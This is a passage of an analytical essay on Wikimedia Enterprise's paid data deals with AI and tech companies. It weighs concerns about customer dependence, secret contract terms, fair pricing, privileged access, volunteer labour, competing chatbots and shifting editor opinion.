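Some editors were worried before Enterprise had any customers. *A future with a for-profit subsidiary?* (Smallbones and WereSpielChequers, 2021) reported that DGG, a long-time Wikipedian, feared "commercial entanglement" and doubted that the Foundation needed more money. *Wikimedia LLC and disinformation in Japan* (Smallbones, 2021) reported that the journalist Noam Cohen warned in Wired that month that the Foundation could come to depend on technology companies' money and expose Wikipedians to commercial influence.

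The Foundation's main answer is the 30% ceiling, which limits only total commercial income. Suppose Google paid $50 million a year, all other customers together paid $10 million, and other income stayed the same. Commercial income would be 23% of the total, well within the limit, but Google alone would provide 19%. It could then put a lot of pressure on the Foundation by threatening to leave. Khattar and Kostakis, in *Mining the commons*, propose limiting the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company or industry may provide, which would close this gap.

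The ceiling also excludes gifts, which a separate policy covers, so a company at the limit could still donate. Technology companies gave the Foundation under $5 million a year before Enterprise existed, according to Smallbones and WereSpielChequers.

The danger of customers gaining influence over Wikipedia is small for now. If every Enterprise customer had left in 2024–25, the Foundation would have lost 4% of its revenue and still had a surplus. Customers also can't order changes to articles, since volunteers decide what articles say. A customer would more likely try to influence the Foundation's own decisions, such as how strictly to block crawlers or what to argue in court.

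In its October 2026 court brief, the Foundation opposed Microsoft's interests on retrieval, though not on training. Microsoft is a defendant in that case and also an Enterprise customer. The Foundation has its own reasons for both positions, so the brief doesn't prove its independence, but an organisation beholden to its customers would probably have kept quiet about retrieval.

### Secret terms

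Khattar and Kostakis accept that AI companies should pay for heavy use, but object to how the Foundation makes the deals. They compare it to enclosure, the historical fencing-off of common land for private gain. They argue that charging becomes enclosure when the terms are "opaque, concentrated, and negotiated without meaningful community oversight".

The Foundation publishes fairly detailed annual accounts for Enterprise and holds public question sessions. In a recorded call in February 2023, staff took questions on the cost of serving free users, the prospects for revenue and the effect on corporate donations (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2023). This is more than many companies offer their shareholders. But the accounts combine all customers, so readers cannot tell whether a single customer provides 10% of the revenue or 80%.

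The Foundation defends customer anonymity by comparing customers to donors and readers, who may also stay anonymous. The comparison is weak for large customers. A $10 donor gets nothing in return, while a company that pays millions has a contract and may want better terms next year. Amazon and Meta were customers before the public knew, so volunteers had no chance to ask about those deals.

Secrecy has hurt the Foundation before. In 2015 its chief executive, Lila Tretikov, pursued a project called the Knowledge Engine with the help of a $250,000 grant that volunteers did not learn about for four months. The project collapsed in early 2016 and Tretikov resigned. Orlowitz, a long-time Wikipedian who recounts the episode, thinks the Foundation learned only to handle secrecy more carefully.

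It could meet much of this objection, without naming anyone or publishing a price, by reporting each year the share of Enterprise's revenue that comes from its largest customer. Outsiders would then have most of what they need to judge dependence on a single customer.

### What is a fair share?

Jimmy Wales argued for the deals in an interview with the Associated Press on 12 January 2026, three days before the announcement. He welcomed AI training on Wikipedia's human-curated text, and said that a model trained only on X, Elon Musk's social network, would be "a very angry AI" (Newsday, 2026). He said he wanted to work with AI companies rather than block them, but that they should pay their "fair share of the cost that you're putting on us" (The Independent, 2026).

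Wales repeated the argument in June. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wales called the Foundation "very successful" at signing agreements and said it was starting to block companies that misbehaved. "Hammering us with millions of requests costs real money," Wales said.

This argument depends on how much the bots cost. HaeB, the editor who criticised the Foundation's 2025 figures on crawlers, had seen no attempt to work that out and suspected that it was a tiny part of the budget. In a comment on Kolbe, Bri and HaeB (2025), in *The "bigg" bosses*, HaeB pointed out that bots already made about 27% of page views in December 2020, compared with 35% in early 2025.

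In August 2026 a commenter in an online discussion of the deals quoted a figure of 600 to 700 hours that engineers had spent fighting scrapers by hand the previous year. That is about a third of one person's working year. NabuKudurru estimated in The Signpost (2026) that the Foundation spends roughly $177,000 per employee, so those hours would have cost around $60,000. That estimate leaves out servers, bandwidth and the work of building lasting defences, which could easily cost far more.

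Still, Enterprise's profit was already larger than the Foundation's hosting bill. By Wales's measure, the companies that pay may be covering their share, and his complaint applies mainly to those that don't.

Other critics would base a fair share on what the companies gain. Orlowitz argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could afford cheques "an order of magnitude bigger than $8.3 million". In *Wikipedia Turned on its Volunteers. Now it's Coming for its Workers*, the blogger Youssuff Quips (2026) calls the current sum "paltry" and suggests that companies unwilling to share their output under Wikipedia's terms license the World Book encyclopedia instead.

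Critics may be right that the companies can afford a higher price, but the Foundation has little means of making them pay it, because the text is free. A higher price would also conflict with the wish for independence. One payment of $83 million, on top of Enterprise's 2024–25 revenue, would bring commercial income to 31% of the total and exceed the ceiling on it. Three such payments would bring it to 56%. If AI companies paid that much each year, Wikipedia would depend on them.

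### Better access for those who pay

Youssuff Quips calls Enterprise a "betrayal" because it gives large AI companies "privileged access" to text that the Foundation does not own. The access is privileged, since only paying customers get the live feed and the service guarantees.

The Wikimedia Foundation promised in *Wikimedia Enterprise signs first deals* (2022) that its public datasets, tools and APIs would remain free for everyone. Wales said in December 2025 that researchers, nonprofits and open-source projects would keep "very generous limits". In an August discussion, a volunteer who reported more than 50,000 edits called the charge of betrayal "patently absurd". The volunteer argued that Enterprise sells a stream of data from the Foundation's servers, and that without it companies would take the same text in ways that burden the site more and earn it nothing.

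Whether the public loses anything depends on the free services, where the record so far is mixed. The free Enterprise trial in 2022 included 10,000 article requests, and a free account now includes 50,000 a month. But the spring 2026 limits reduced how much anonymous programs can take from the public APIs. Those APIs are still free, so the Foundation has kept its 2022 promise, but neither that promise nor the 2025 policy sets a minimum amount of free use. A rule against lowering free limits to increase sales would answer Youssuff Quips better than the ceiling does.

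### Unpaid work and the money it earns

Youssuff Quips writes that "volunteers are working for big tech for free," and the Foundation sells access to their labour. Volunteers agreed to commercial use when they licensed their text, as several people replied in the August discussion. But that doesn't mean they agreed on how the Foundation should spend the money it earns from delivering the text.

The money goes into the Foundation's general fund, where it may pay for servers, salaries or grants. Khattar and Kostakis would rather reserve it for Wikipedia's poorer language editions, community governance and support for contributors. That would give volunteers a visible return, but a grant programme that depended on Enterprise's income would be the first to lose money if a customer left, while the general fund spreads that risk across everything it pays for.

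The Foundation spends about 13% of its revenue on grants to the community, and NabuKudurru wants it to spend at least 25%, partly to pay people who now edit or organise in their spare time. This would take roughly another $20 million a year, enough to employ 266 people at an average US salary by the op-ed's estimate. Enterprise's entire profit would cover about a fifth of that. Some early readers worried that pay would change why people contribute. NabuKudurru found this unconvincing, since the Foundation attracts its own staff with high salaries.

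In 2021 the editor Guy Macon objected to using donated money to build a product for Google and Amazon, and said the companies should pay for its development themselves. Donors did bear the risk. Enterprise has since earned back its early losses, but that may not answer the objection to using donations this way.

Youssuff Quips also accuses the Foundation of failing to defend the volunteers' licence. The essay treats every chatbot answer that reuses article text as a violation unless the company shares the answer under the same terms, but this overlooks fair use. In the August discussion, Youssuff Quips asked why the Foundation had not at least sent the companies cease-and-desist letters over the load on its servers. Another commenter asked who the letters should go to, since many scrapers hide behind the home connections of people in countries such as Brazil. The Foundation can't easily write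 to hidden scrapers, but it could write to OpenAI, whose address is well known. In its brief two months later, the Foundation publicly defended the licence against at least one use.

### Helping products that compete with Wikipedia

The editor Chess expressed this fear most bitterly in a comment on the 2022 announcement. Chess predicted that Wikipedia would have no visitors, because Google would have "siphoned them off" to its fact panels, and no editors who cared, because nobody would have heard of their work. The announcement concerned one search engine, but the prediction applies at least as well to chatbots.

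Enterprise improves the products that compete with Wikipedia. A chatbot with the live feed can report an election result within seconds of a volunteer's edit, so users have less need to open the article. None of the rules addresses this. The human-rights review covers harm to people, so a company could pass it even if its product took half of Wikipedia's readers.

Refusing to sell would achieve little, though. The Foundation would lose the fee, and the competitor could still build a slower copy from the free sources. Wales called the 8% fall in human traffic "meaningful" but "not a disaster", noting that Wikipedia lives on donations. Donations do protect it in the short run, but many donors first see the appeal while reading an article, so fewer readers could eventually mean fewer donors.

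A stronger reply is that contracts give the Foundation a way to ask for something besides money. The Foundation reports that its relationships with customers make it easier to press for better attribution. Bernadette Meehan told Reuters before becoming its chief executive in January 2026 that she wanted to fix the lack of clear attribution. The 2025 policy does not mention attribution, though it could have made it a condition of every contract.

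### Did editors change their minds?

Opinion in 2021 was divided. Smallbones and WereSpielChequers found that many Wikipedians were glad large technology companies would pay. One of them, the administrator Johnuniq, called a paid API "desirable". On Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss the movement as a whole, someone titled a section of the Enterprise discussion page "Letting the wolves in at the door".

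The January 2026 announcement drew much less reaction. Bri and Smallbones (2026) gave it one paragraph in *Every view on the 25th anniversary of everything*, under a headline describing it as the same as the old deal. The only reader comment below the article was about a feature of Wikipedia's mobile app. Editors may have accepted Enterprise by then, or they may have had nothing to say about contracts they could not read.

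Anger returned that summer, this time over staff dismissals. In May the Foundation dismissed Brooke Vibber, the long-time lead developer of MediaWiki, and disbanded the team that built features volunteers had asked for. Vibber and most of the team's engineers were union organisers, according to Orlowitz. The Foundation denied firing anyone for union activity. More than 700 people signed two petitions in support of the staff, one of which raised the possibility of an editing strike.

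Youssuff Quips's essay came out of this dispute and presents Enterprise as an earlier example of the Foundation acting against its community. In the August discussion, several people who supported the union rejected the essay's point about Enterprise. One claimed, without giving evidence, that the community "broadly supports" Enterprise. Others said they had stopped donating.

These are the views of a few dozen people who chose to comment. There appears to be no survey or vote of editors on Enterprise, so it is impossible to say whether most volunteers changed their minds. The critics' emphasis shifted from whether the Foundation should run a business at all to whether they trust the people running it. Orlowitz condemned the dismissals but still called charging AI companies the Foundation's smartest move in years.
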